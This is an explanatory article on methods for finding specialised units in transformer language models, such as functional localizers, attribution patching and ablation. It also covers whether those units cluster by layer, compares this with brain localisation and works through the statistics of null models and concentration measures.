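# Where specialised units sit in neural networks: clustered or spread out, and how this compares with brain localisation

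## How specialised units are found

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations, and each number it computes along the way is a unit. Researchers call a unit specialised if it takes larger values for one kind of input than for another, or if it matters more for one kind of task, such as making a verb agree with its subject, adding two numbers or working out what another person believes. Neuroscientists have long studied specialisation in the human brain, and have mapped parts that respond to faces, to sentences or to stories about other people's thoughts. Several groups have recently applied methods from neuroscience to large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Specialised units might be concentrated in a few layers of such a model or scattered through all of them, and which pattern researchers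 find depends a good deal on how they select the units and what they compare them with.

### Inside a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. Text enters it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, also called blocks. LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its vectors has 4,096 coordinates.

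Each layer starts with an attention step. For every position in the text, several attention heads compute weights over that position and the ones before it, then bring in a weighted mix of the information there. In "The keys on the table", attention can carry the fact that "keys" is plural to the last position, where the model has to choose between "is" and "are". The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) step follows and processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and uses a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries in the longer list are the MLP neurons. Each neuron has its own row in the second matrix, and its activity sets how much of that fixed vector the layer adds.

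Neither step overwrites the vector it starts from. If *a* is the vector that enters a layer and *c* the one that leaves it, the layer computes, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set it out,

b = a + Attention(a)

c = b + MLP(b)

with a rescaling step called layer normalisation left out for simplicity. The running vector is the residual stream. After any layer it equals the original token vector plus everything that the attention and MLP steps have added so far. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a further function turns the scores into probabilities. The gap between two logits, such as that of "are" minus that of "is", gives a single number for how strongly the model leans towards one answer.

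Researchers can study either the coordinates of the residual stream after a given layer or MLP neurons. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use "neuron" only for values that have just passed through a nonlinear function, and "unit" or "dimension" for the rest. Many papers use the terms more loosely, so a claim about "neurons" may concern the residual stream. The distinction matters because, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, applying a nonlinear function to each value separately makes individual neurons more likely to carry a meaning of their own. If a network consisted only of matrix multiplications, one could rotate the vectors between two layers and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the output, so no single coordinate would mean anything in particular. The nonlinear function prevents this.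 The argument does not cover the coordinates of the residual stream, since the layers only add to them.

Even an MLP neuron seldom responds to only one concept. Barez and colleagues describe the common case of a neuron that responds strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection, called polysemanticity. "Specialised" therefore has to mean that a unit responds more to one kind of input than to others, or matters more for one kind of task than for others, even if it also does other things.

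### Existence, location and need

A statement such as "this model has a language network" can mean that some units respond more to language than to other input, that those units are grouped together somewhere in the model, or that the model depends on them to handle language. Discussions of specialisation often shift between these meanings.

Whether specialised units exist, where they sit and whether the model depends on them are separate questions, and evidence on one does not settle the others. If 1,000 units respond more strongly to sums than to ordinary prose, and nearly all of them sit in layer 20, the model might still do its arithmetic with other units, while the 1,000 only respond to digits in the text. If switching off a set of units spread evenly across every layer ruins a model's arithmetic, the model depends on those units even though they are not clustered. Researchers test existence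 by comparing responses with what chance would produce, location by counting the selected units in each layer, and dependence by interfering with the units and checking how the model's answers change. All three tests require a list of units, which much of the recent work produces with either a functional localizer or attribution patching.

### The functional localizer

A functional localizer is a contrast between two sets of stimuli that differ, as far as possible, only in the feature being studied. Brain-imaging researchers use such contrasts to find the areas that respond to language. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied almost the same contrast to language models.

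1. Give the model 240 sentences of 12 words each and 240 strings of 12 non-words each, from the same materials that people read in the scanner. Models split words into varying numbers of tokens, so cut every item off at 12 tokens.
2. Record the residual stream at the final token after every layer. Each coordinate in each layer counts as a separate unit.
3. For each unit, compare its 240 values for sentences with its 240 values for non-words by means of a Welch t-test.
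4. Rank all the units in the model by the resulting t and keep the top 1%.

The t-test divides the difference between two averages by a measure of how much the values vary:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the unit's mean responses to sentences and to non-words, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items, both 240. The calculation uses the absolute values of the responses, as Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) specify for their own use of the method in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. A unit with strongly negative responses to sentences therefore counts as a strong responder.

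The ranking depends as much on how consistent a unit's responses are as on how large the difference between conditions is, so a small, very reliable difference can rank above a large, variable one. Suppose a unit has a mean magnitude of 1.2 for sentences and 0.9 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both conditions. Its t is 0.3 / √(0.25/240 + 0.25/240), or about 6.6. A unit with half that difference but a quarter of the standard deviation has a t of about 13.

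A model with 32 layers of 4,096 units each has 131,072 units in total, and the top 1%, rounded down, is 1,310. AlKhamissi and colleagues set no quota per layer, so all 1,310 could in principle come from a single layer. That is why it is worth counting afterwards how many fall in each layer.

Researchers change the contrast to look for units that serve other functions. For effortful reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared 100 hard sums, on numbers between 100 and 200, with 100 easy ones, on numbers from 1 to 20. For reasoning about other minds, they compared 10 stories in which someone holds a false belief with 10 in which a photograph, map or sign shows an outdated state of affairs. Ten stories of each kind is a small sample for a test on 131,072 units, since some units will reach high values by chance. For both the sums and the stories, they averaged over all the tokens of an item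 instead of taking the last. Kryvosheieva and colleagues narrowed the contrast to grammar, using 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 English constructions. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and a minimally different ungrammatical one.

The procedure always selects the top 1% of units, even in a model with no specialised units, so the list by itself cannot show that specialisation exists. Kryvosheieva and colleagues list another limitation, which is that selecting a top percentage may miss a function that the model spreads more widely. If 20,000 units each contribute a little, hardly any of them might stand out.

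The more serious problem is that the t-test shows whether a unit's activity differs between the stimuli, but not whether that activity affects the model's output. Sentences differ from strings of non-words in familiar vocabulary, grammar, meaning and predictability all at once, and a unit can track any of these without the rest of the model using its activity.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates how much each unit affects the model's output. It approximates a more laborious experiment, activation patching, in which researchers run the model on a prompt, replace a single unit's activity with its value on a contrasting prompt, and measure how the answer changes. Each replacement needs its own run, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron values to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting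 each neuron once at each position.

Gradients give a faster way to estimate the effect of swapping a neuron's value between two prompts. The gradient of the output with respect to a neuron is the rate at which the output changes when the neuron's value changes very slightly. Multiplying this rate by the difference in the neuron's value between the two prompts gives the estimate. Two forward runs of the model and one backward run, which computes the gradients, are enough to produce estimates for every neuron at once.

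Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, applied this to the MLP neurons of six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For neuron *i* the score is

aᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

where zᵢ is the neuron's value on the original prompt, zᵢ′ its value on the alternative prompt, and L the logit difference between the two answers. Their illustration is subject-verb agreement. The original prompt, "The keys on the table", calls for "are", and the alternative, "The key on the table", calls for "is". A neuron that is active for plural subjects and quiet for singular ones has a large activation difference. But many neurons may register the difference between "key" and "keys" without any effect on the verb, and for those the gradient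 is close to zero, and so is the product. With made-up numbers, a neuron that goes from 0.5 on "key" to 2.0 on "keys" and has a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.15. One with the same response and a gradient of 0.001 scores a hundredth of that.

Several smaller choices affect which neurons are selected. Han and colleagues kept only problems on which the model answered both versions correctly, and only pairs of prompts with equal numbers of tokens. They computed the scores at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the answer, and summed them over all the examples of a task. The scores therefore leave out neurons that contribute earlier in the prompt, such as at the word "keys". They then selected the top 0.1% of the neurons with positive scores, meaning those whose activity on the original prompt supports the right answer. This gave between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the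 model.

The score is also only a linear estimate. It assumes that the output changes in proportion to the change in the neuron's value, but the true response is usually curved. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) write the true effect as a Taylor series, of which attribution patching keeps only the first term. For a change of size δ in a neuron's value, the leading error term is ½δ²L″, where L″ measures how sharply the response curves, so doubling the change roughly quadruples the error. They trace most of the curvature to the network downstream rather than to the neuron's own nonlinear function, so inspecting the neuron alone is not enough to judge whether its score is reliable.

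Kramár and colleagues describe two ways in which the estimate can miss an important unit. Sometimes a value feeds into a function that is flat at that point, as when an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one word. The gradient there is almost zero, although a big enough change would shift the weight. In other cases, a unit affects the output both directly and through later layers, the two effects nearly cancel, and a small error in one of them makes the estimated total far too small. Falsely high scores are less of a worry because researchers can run the real patching experiment on the top-scoring units and remove any that fail, but this check doesn't catch units whose scores were too low to make the list.

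The size of the errors in practice is not entirely clear. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), whose method Han and colleagues follow, compared estimated with measured effects for the connections between model components. The match was fairly weak, with one accounting for about a quarter of the variation in the other (R² = 0.27). In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) report that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a small example on GPT-2. If errors are generally concentrated like this, a list of two thousand neurons can be sound on the whole while any single entry remains doubtful. Han and colleagues point to a benchmark of interpretability methods on which attribution patching comes close to the best results.

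The two groups also apply their methods to different sets of units. AlKhamissi and colleagues rank residual-stream coordinates and keep the top 1%, whereas Han and colleagues rank MLP neurons and keep the top 0.1%. If their maps of where language units lie disagree, the cause may be the set of units, the cut-off or the scoring rule rather than anything about the models.

### Switching units off

Ablation directly tests whether a model needs particular units. Researchers remove the units' normal activity, run the model again and see what it can no longer do. Because a unit in a running network always has some value, they have to replace its normal value with another.

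Zero ablation sets the unit's value to zero. This is simple, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues use it for their main experiments, but the unit may rarely take that value. Later layers then receive input unlike anything in training, which can by itself lower performance. Mean ablation substitutes the unit's average over many inputs, which preserves its usual level but removes whatever varied between inputs. Counterfactual ablation, which Ferrando and colleagues call a resample intervention, substitutes the unit's value on one contrasting input. For "The keys on the table", the substitute is the unit's value on "The key on the table". Han and colleagues prefer this version because it keeps activity within its natural range. It is also a narrow test, because the unit still supplies whatever the two prompts share and only the information about singular and plural changes.

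Barez and colleagues measure necessity as the share of performance that the model loses, which is 1 minus the performance after ablation divided by the performance before. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% gives 0.25. This measure doesn't correct for guessing. On questions with four options, a fall from 80% to 25% leaves the model at chance, so the ability is gone, but the score is only 0.69. Switching off specialised units also doesn't show whether they could do the job alone. To test this sufficiency, researchers keep the normal activity of the chosen units, give everything else substitute values, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

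A small drop in performance is harder to interpret than a large one. Ferrando and colleagues warn of self-repair, in which changes in later components compensate for the intervention. A unit may therefore have contributed to the model's performance even if removing it has little effect.

### Null models

If a researcher ablates 1,310 units and accuracy on a grammar test falls by five points, the drop means little until it is compared with the effect of ablating any other 1,310 units. A null model provides this comparison by describing what the results would look like if the effect of interest were absent. Researchers usually build one by repeating the whole analysis with one element randomised.

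Controls for specialised units most often change which units are tested. AlKhamissi and colleagues randomly drew an equal number of units from those their language localizer had not selected, and ran the same tests on them. They repeated the draw three times for each model. Some of these control units may have just missed the cut-off and so been fairly selective for language too, which if anything makes the comparison stricter.

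To test whether two halves of their grammar materials identify the same units, Kryvosheieva and colleagues calculate the overlap expected by chance and use it as a baseline. If 1% of a model's units are picked at random twice, each unit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in both sets. In the model with 131,072 units, two random lists of 1,310 would share about 13.

A comparison with random units does not rule out every uninteresting explanation. Some units vary widely whatever the input, and a selection procedure might pick them repeatedly. To check for this, Kryvosheieva and colleagues took the 1,000 grammatical sentences for each construction, relabelled half of them "ungrammatical" and ran the localizer on this sham contrast. If it consistently selected the same units, grammaticality could not be the reason. Han and colleagues tested whether tasks from the same domain share more neurons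 than tasks from different domains. They randomly reassigned the domain labels among the tasks 10,000 times and recomputed the difference each time, leaving the lists of neurons unchanged.

Such comparisons are not yet routine. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines, including random activations, as a persistent weakness of interpretability research. Different questions also need different null models. Shuffling task labels can show whether different domains use different neurons, but not whether those neurons cluster in particular layers.

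## What location means inside an artificial network

A neuron in the brain has a measurable physical position, whereas a unit in an artificial network is a number in a computer's memory that could be stored elsewhere without changing the network's answers. Any location the unit has must therefore come from its role in the calculation.

### Places a unit can have

A unit's simplest location is its depth, meaning the layer that computes it. Within a layer, a unit also belongs to either the attention step or the MLP step. Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran their grammar localizer on the output of each step before it was added to the residual stream. Units that responded to agreement were mostly in MLP steps. Units for constructions that link more distant words, such as questions in which "what" is the object of a later verb, were mostly in attention steps. They suggest that MLPs handle local dependencies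 and attention handles long-distance ones. But an MLP unit that checks a verb against its subject still relies on attention to bring in the subject's number.

Each unit in the attention step belongs to a head, which has its own weights and its own pattern of attention to earlier tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, the MLP step contains several alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. An MLP neuron's location therefore includes its expert as well as its layer. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, point out that this routing is local, with a separate decision for each token in each layer. Expert 5 in one layer has no built-in link to expert 5 in the next.

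Finally, a unit has a position in the wiring, defined by where its input comes from and where its output goes. This position need not match the unit's depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied Llama 3.1 70B by removing one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer in turn and measuring how much the later layer's output changed. A large change indicates that the later layer builds directly on the earlier one, and such pairs were not always close together in the stack.

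### Order within a layer

Software numbers the neurons in a layer, and it is tempting to treat neurons 500 and 501 as neighbours. A small example shows why they aren't. Take a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights, adds the results and replaces a negative sum with zero. The output adds up the hidden values, each multiplied by an outgoing weight. For the input (2, 1):

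| Neuron | Incoming weights | Value | Outgoing weight | Contribution to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 1, −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | −1, 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The output is 6 − 1 + 0 = 5. If we store the neurons in the order C, A, B and move each one's incoming and outgoing weights with it, the hidden values become (0, 3, 1), the outgoing weights become (4, 2, −1), and the output is still 0 + 6 − 1 = 5. With the input (1, 3), both versions give 16. If the outgoing weights stayed in their old order, the first input would give 0 − 3 + 4 = 1 instead of 5.

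The same holds for any input and any number of neurons, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Write the network as y = Vσ(Wx), where W holds the incoming weights, V the outgoing ones, and σ is the nonlinear function applied to each neuron separately. If P is a matrix that reorders the neurons, then

(VPᵀ) σ(PWx) = VPᵀP σ(Wx) = Vσ(Wx)

since applying σ and reordering can happen in either sequence, and PᵀP cancels out. This property is called permutation symmetry. Three neurons have 6 equivalent orders, and ten have 3,628,800.

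Attention heads within a layer can be swapped in the same way, as can experts if the router's weights move with them. The coordinates of the residual stream can also be reordered, provided that every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it is reordered to match. An ordinary network therefore has no contiguity within a layer. If twenty arithmetic neurons had consecutive numbers, that would only reflect the order in which the file stores them. Contiguity requires an added layout, as in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026), which placed units on a sheet and trained neighbours to respond alike.

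Reordering the neurons within a layer does not change their depth, their inputs and outputs, or the type of component, attention head or expert they belong to.

### Whether layers are interchangeable

Layers run in a fixed order, so layer 20 can use results from layer 5, but layer 5 can use results from layer 20 only after the model has produced a token and read it back in as input. Changing the order of two operations generally changes the result. For example, if one layer adds 1 and another doubles, an input of 3 gives 8 when the addition comes first and 7 when the doubling does. If trained layers were always this sensitive to order, each depth would be a distinct place, and moving a layer would wreck the model.

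Trained transformers usually still work when a single layer is deleted or two adjacent layers are swapped. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) deleted one layer at a time and found that only the first was crucial. Removing any other barely worsened predictions. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, which kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. In the middle of the network, swapping two adjacent layers did less harm than deleting one. The residual stream partly explains this tolerance, because deleting a layer removes only what that layer adds to the stream and leaves all the earlier additions in place.

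Two layers can tolerate being swapped without being able to substitute for each other, though, and *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) tests the two properties separately. Replacement copies one layer's weights over another's, so one of the two computations is lost. Interchange swaps the layers' positions, so both computations still run. Garcia measured the effect of each change by the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is zero if they are identical. Interchange never disrupted the output more than replacement in any model and layer pair tested, and the gap between the two grew during training in Pythia models. This is consistent with layers learning different computations whose exact order matters less than their presence.

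How replaceable a layer is also depends on its position. In GPT-2-Medium, which has 24 layers, 98 of the 276 pairs of layers scored below 0.10 on the replacement test, and nine of the ten closest pairs lay within layers 4 to 8 (counting from 0). Every pair that included the first layer scored above 2. Garcia reports the same for the last layer, but this seems inconsistent with another figure in the paper, which includes the last two layers among the similar pairs.

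Similarity between layers' activations is a poor guide to which layer can be removed safely. In Qwen3-8B, layer 7 was the safest to remove according to a standard measure of that similarity, but removing it raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 9.6%. Removing layer 17, the safest according to the interchange test, raised perplexity by 2.5%.

Westerhoff and colleagues found sharper boundaries when they skipped or repeated every possible run of consecutive layers in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions collapsed when the run included layers from both before and after layer 6. Skipping layers past layer 25 did little harm, and repeating layers 18 to 22 slightly improved accuracy. These results cover one model and one benchmark, but the same two boundaries appeared in a separate measure of how similar the layers' output distributions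 are.

Differences between layers also last through training. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, bypassed one layer at a time at five stages of training and counted how often the model's top prediction changed. They left out the first and last layers, which are well-known special cases. The ranking of layers by sensitivity had a median correlation of 0.91 between neighbouring stages and 0.68 between the first and last stages, which suggests that layers are not interchangeable. The size of the effects changed much more than the ranking, with a fifth of the layers typically accounting for about two thirds of the total change.

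### Repeating layers

The gains from repeating layers suggest that some consecutive layers act as a group. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports modest but consistent improvements from running some layers of a finished model more than once. But the depth of the best layers to repeat varies between models. According to *CircuitProbe* (2026), they are layers 7–9 in Qwen2.5-32B and layers 12–14 in Devstral-24B, with no known rule connecting the two. The same paper proposes that useful blocks lie in the first 10–25% or the last 5–15% of a model, but the block that Westerhoff and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B lies just past the middle.

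Larger rearrangements of a network's layers can correct some wrong answers, but no single new order is generally better than the trained one. Westerhoff and colleagues searched for ways of skipping and repeating layers that would correct wrong answers to maths questions. With a fixed menu of 100 layer sequences, at least one sequence gave the right answer on 72% of questions, against 28% for the normal order. Having 100 attempts makes success much easier, though, and picking the right sequence in advance proved hard. A small network trained to do so ranked the normal order first for every question in the main setup. The fixes were also fragile, since undoing one change in a sequence with several broke the fix 45–67% of the time, depending on the model.

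### How models use their depth

Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and tracked the effect on all later layers. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later layers considerably, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on them, even though it affected the final output about as much as skipping an earlier layer. They conclude that the layers in the second half make mostly independent adjustments to the prediction. The order of two units in that half may therefore matter little.

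They also tested how layers correspond between models of different sizes. For every pair of layers in Qwen 2.5 1.5B (28 layers) and Qwen 2.5 14B (48 layers), they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. Predictions were best between layers at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the small model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the large one. This is a good reason to compare models by percentage of depth instead of layer number.

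Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the point where Qwen 2.5 models stop building new features and start refining a prediction. One measure finds where layers stop cancelling what is already in the residual stream and begin to reinforce it. On a test of everyday language understanding, this happened between 58% and 69% of the way through four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Neither harder problems nor training in long written reasoning consistently moved it deeper. But a second measure, based on when the most likely next tokens begin to match the final ones, put the change at 86–97%. The stability across model sizes is more convincing than any particular figure for where the change occurs.

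Lad and colleagues divide a model's whole depth into four stages. Early layers combine tokens into words and names, the next ones build up features of the text, later ones turn those features into candidate predictions, and the last ones remove candidates that no longer fit. They describe the boundaries as fuzzy and say the stages can overlap. Overall, the evidence supports depth as a real but coarse location, since the difference between 2% and 50% of the way through a model means a lot but a difference as small as 50% to 53% often means very little.

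In some newer designs, even a neuron's depth is not fixed. A looped model runs the same layers several times. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) trained one with four distinct layers that run six times, for an effective depth of 24. An MLP neuron in its second layer works at depths 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22. Swapping layers harmed this model much more than an ordinary one. A version that looped only its middle layers, with separate layers at the start and end, was about as robust as the ordinary model. In *Library of Layers (LoL)*, Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026) built a model that sets the order of its layers as it runs. It learned different patterns for different languages and scripts, so a neuron's depth in such a model can depend on the text.

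### One coordinate, many layers

In an ordinary transformer, an MLP neuron belongs to one layer. A coordinate of the residual stream runs through every layer, but the localizer studies count it as a separate unit after each one.

Suppose that layer 10 of a 32-layer model adds 2 to coordinate 700 when the input is a sentence and nothing when it is a string of non-words. If no later layer changes that coordinate, the difference appears after every layer from 10 to 32, so one addition produces 23 selective units. In the model with 131,072 units from the previous section, 57 such coordinates would fill the list of 1,310. A chart would show language units spread evenly over more than two thirds of the model, even though layer 10 alone produced the difference.

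Real coordinates change more than this, since later layers keep adding to them. Csordás and colleagues found that many layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B partly cancel what is already in the stream. Layers in the second half, except the last few, make contributions that are small compared with the stream. Coordinates there should change slowly from one layer to the next, so repeated counting is likely to be worst there. A high t-value at layer 25 shows that the difference is easy to detect at that layer, but a much earlier layer may have created it.

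Kryvosheieva and colleagues largely avoided this problem in their finer search by recording what each attention or MLP step adds, since each addition comes from one layer. Studying MLP neurons also largely avoids it. Comparisons of residual-stream units with a random draw have to allow for the repeats, because 23 readings of one coordinate are not independent findings.

### Units and directions

All of this assumes that single units are the right things to locate. A model can also store information along a direction, a fixed pattern of values across many units. For example, a feature might add 0.0625 to each of a residual stream's 4,096 coordinates when the input is a sentence. If each coordinate also varies randomly from item to item, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 1, then with 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, the expected t for any one coordinate is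 0.0625 / √(1/240 + 1/240), or about 0.7, before taking absolute values. Roughly a quarter of irrelevant units would score at least that high by chance.

Adding up all 4,096 coordinates and dividing by 64, the square root of 4,096, keeps the standard deviation of the random variation at 1, but the difference between conditions becomes 4,096 × 0.0625 / 64 = 4, and t is about 44. The function is therefore easy to detect along this single direction, even though it is spread evenly across all the units and almost undetectable in any one of them. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that a different choice of basis might reveal structure of this sort.

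A direction is easy to find, however, because the difference in average activity between any two sets of stimuli defines one. A direction is more interesting if it also separates new stimuli, or if changing the activity along it changes the model's answers.

Directions that do not line up with units may be useful to a network. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Three features can share two units if their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. When only the first feature is active, reading along its direction gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a nonlinear function can set to zero. If the first two are active together, reading along either of their directions gives only 0.5, so superposition works best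 when few features are active at once. It also produces polysemantic units, such as the first unit here, which responds to all three features.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to find such directions. It rewrites an activity vector x as a sum of feature directions, x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ + b, where fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ its direction and b a constant. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, describe a typical training objective, which is to minimise

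‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second counts the active features, and λ sets the balance between them. The autoencoder in the main analysis had about 16,000 features, of which 41 were active on average. These features tend to be easier to interpret than neurons because they respond in more consistent contexts.

Even a direction may be too simple a unit of description. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) considers concepts that form a curve or surface, with many features each covering a small patch. For instance, a model could represent dates as a single smooth curve that an autoencoder divides into dozens of features, one for each short period. Whether that counts as one compact representation or dozens of scattered ones depends on whether we describe the curve or the features.

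### The "lobes" of feature space

Li and colleagues reported that features cluster into "lobes", which they compare to functional regions of the brain. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, and studied features in the residual stream after layer 12. For every pair of features, they recorded how often both were active within the same block of 256 tokens. They grouped features that tended to occur together, without using the features' directions. With two groups, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split roughly into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers.

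They then grouped the same features again, this time by geometry, using the angles between their directions, and checked how well the two groupings agreed. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction alone. As baselines, they shuffled the labels of the geometric groups in the first test and replaced the feature directions with random ones in the second. The real results were 954 and 74 standard deviations from these baselines, respectively. This rules out chance but does not measure how sharp the borders between lobes are.

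This space is the set of possible directions of activity at one layer, and two features are close in it if the angle between their directions is small. The code and mathematics lobe does not correspond to a patch of units or a run of layers, because a single feature may involve thousands of coordinates and all the features analysed come from the same layer. The two-dimensional pictures of the lobes are projections that place similar directions near each other. Reordering the coordinates of the residual stream would not change the angles or the lobes.

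## Measuring concentration against random units

The most direct way to find out whether specialised units cluster by depth is to count how many lie in each layer. Even randomly chosen units would fall more often in some layers than in others, so uneven counts alone do not show clustering. A researcher also needs a measure of how uneven the counts are and a null model of how uneven they would be by chance.

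### Measures of concentration

Suppose a researcher selects k units from a model with L layers, and kᵢ of them lie in layer i. The layer's share is

pᵢ = kᵢ / k

If a model's L layers are all the same size, an even spread puts 1/L of the selected units in each layer, or 3.1% in a 32-layer model. If the layers differ in size, one can divide each layer's share of the selected units by its share of all units in the model. A result of 2 means the layer has twice as many selected units as an even spread would give it.

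Entropy combines the shares into one number:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Empty layers add nothing to the sum. H is 0 if one layer holds all the selected units and ln L if all L layers hold the same number. The exponential, exp(H), is easier to interpret because it gives the effective number of layers, which is the number of equally filled layers that would have the same entropy. If half the selected units lie in layer 20 of a 32-layer model and the rest are spread evenly over the other 31 layers, H is 2.41 and the effective number of layers is about 11.

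Entropy does not depend on the order of the layers. Units split equally between layers 5 and 6 have an effective number of 2, and so do units split equally between layers 5 and 30. The mean depth distance, which is the average of |d − d′| over all pairs of selected units in layers d and d′, separates these cases. It is about 0.5 for layers 5 and 6, and about 12.5 for layers 5 and 30. An even spread over L layers gives (L² − 1)/3L, which is 10.7 for 32 layers. Two tight but distant clusters can therefore have a larger mean distance than evenly spread units, so it makes sense to report both measures. To compare models of different depths, one can divide the effective number by L and the mean distance by L − 1.

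### Drawing units at random

The simplest random-unit null treats every possible set of k units from the model's N units as equally likely. This is the same as drawing k balls from a bag without putting any back. For a layer with n units, the probability of drawing exactly x of them is

P(x) = C(n, x) × C(N − n, k − x) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The numerator counts the ways to take x units from the layer and the rest from elsewhere, and the denominator counts all possible selections. This is the hypergeometric distribution, and its mean and variance are

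mean = k × n/N

variance = k × (n/N) × (1 − n/N) × (N − k)/(N − 1)

The last factor reflects the lack of replacement and stays close to 1 when k is a small part of N.

The language localizer, for example, selects 1,310 residual-stream units from a model with 32 layers of 4,096 units. If the units were drawn at random, each layer would hold 1,310/32, or about 41, on average. The variance would be 40.9 × 31/32 × 0.99, or about 39.3, so the standard deviation would be about 6.3. In roughly 95% of random draws, a given layer holds between 29 and 53 units. The fullest of the 32 layers typically holds about 54, so anyone testing whether the fullest layer is unusual should compare it with the fullest layer in each random draw.

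Almost any real profile will fail this test. A layer with 5% of the selected units has 65 or 66 of them, almost four standard deviations above the mean, though it looks unremarkable on a chart. If half the layers hold 20% more units than expected and the other half 20% fewer, the usual chi-square statistic, Σ(kᵢ − 41)²/41, comes to 52, and anything above 45 is significant at the 5% level for 32 layers. Yet these units are not clustered in any ordinary sense, since the effective number of layers is 31.4, compared with an average of about 31.6 for random draws.

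The chi-square result also depends heavily on how many units the researcher selects. With the same 20% tilt, 100 units give a chi-square of 4, which is far from significant, and 6,553 units give more than 260. A significant result shows only that the units were not drawn evenly from the whole model, and there was little reason to expect that they would be. The effective number of layers and its distance from the random value are more informative.

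Formal tests of whether units concentrate at particular depths are hard to find in the work on language models. Kryvosheieva et al. and Han et al. chart their units by layer but don't compare the charts with a null model. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp et al. (2026) looked for units involved in reasoning about other minds and described the results as "non-random across layers". The cross-validation they report alongside this shows that the difference in the selected units' responses also appears with new stimuli, but it doesn't test how the units are distributed across layers.

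### Correcting for the number of units

Small selections look concentrated even when they are random. Twenty units drawn at random from a 32-layer model land in about 15 different layers, so their effective number of layers averages 15 at most. The 31.6 expected for 1,310 random units is therefore the wrong baseline for a selection of 20.

*Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination* (Jones, Richards and colleagues, 2026) dealt with the same problem in a model of nerve cells. The artificial neurons receive inputs through synapses on several branches. The 200 input channels form 20 blocks of 10, and channels in the same block tend to be active together. To see whether a branch gathers its synapses from a few blocks, Jones and colleagues followed these steps.

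1. Add up the weights of the branch's synapses in each block, and divide by the total to get each block's share.
2. Compute the entropy of the shares.
3. Move the synapses to randomly chosen channels, keeping their number and weights, and compute the entropy again. Do this 2,000 times and take the average.
4. Divide the observed entropy by that average.

A result below 1 means that the synapses are more clustered than expected by chance, and a result above 1 means that they are more spread out. For example, a branch with four equally strong synapses, two in each of two blocks, has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. Four synapses placed at random have an average entropy of 1.29, so the normalised value is 0.54. If the entropy were instead divided by its largest possible value for 20 blocks, which is 3.0, even a random branch would score 0.43 on average and look strongly clustered.

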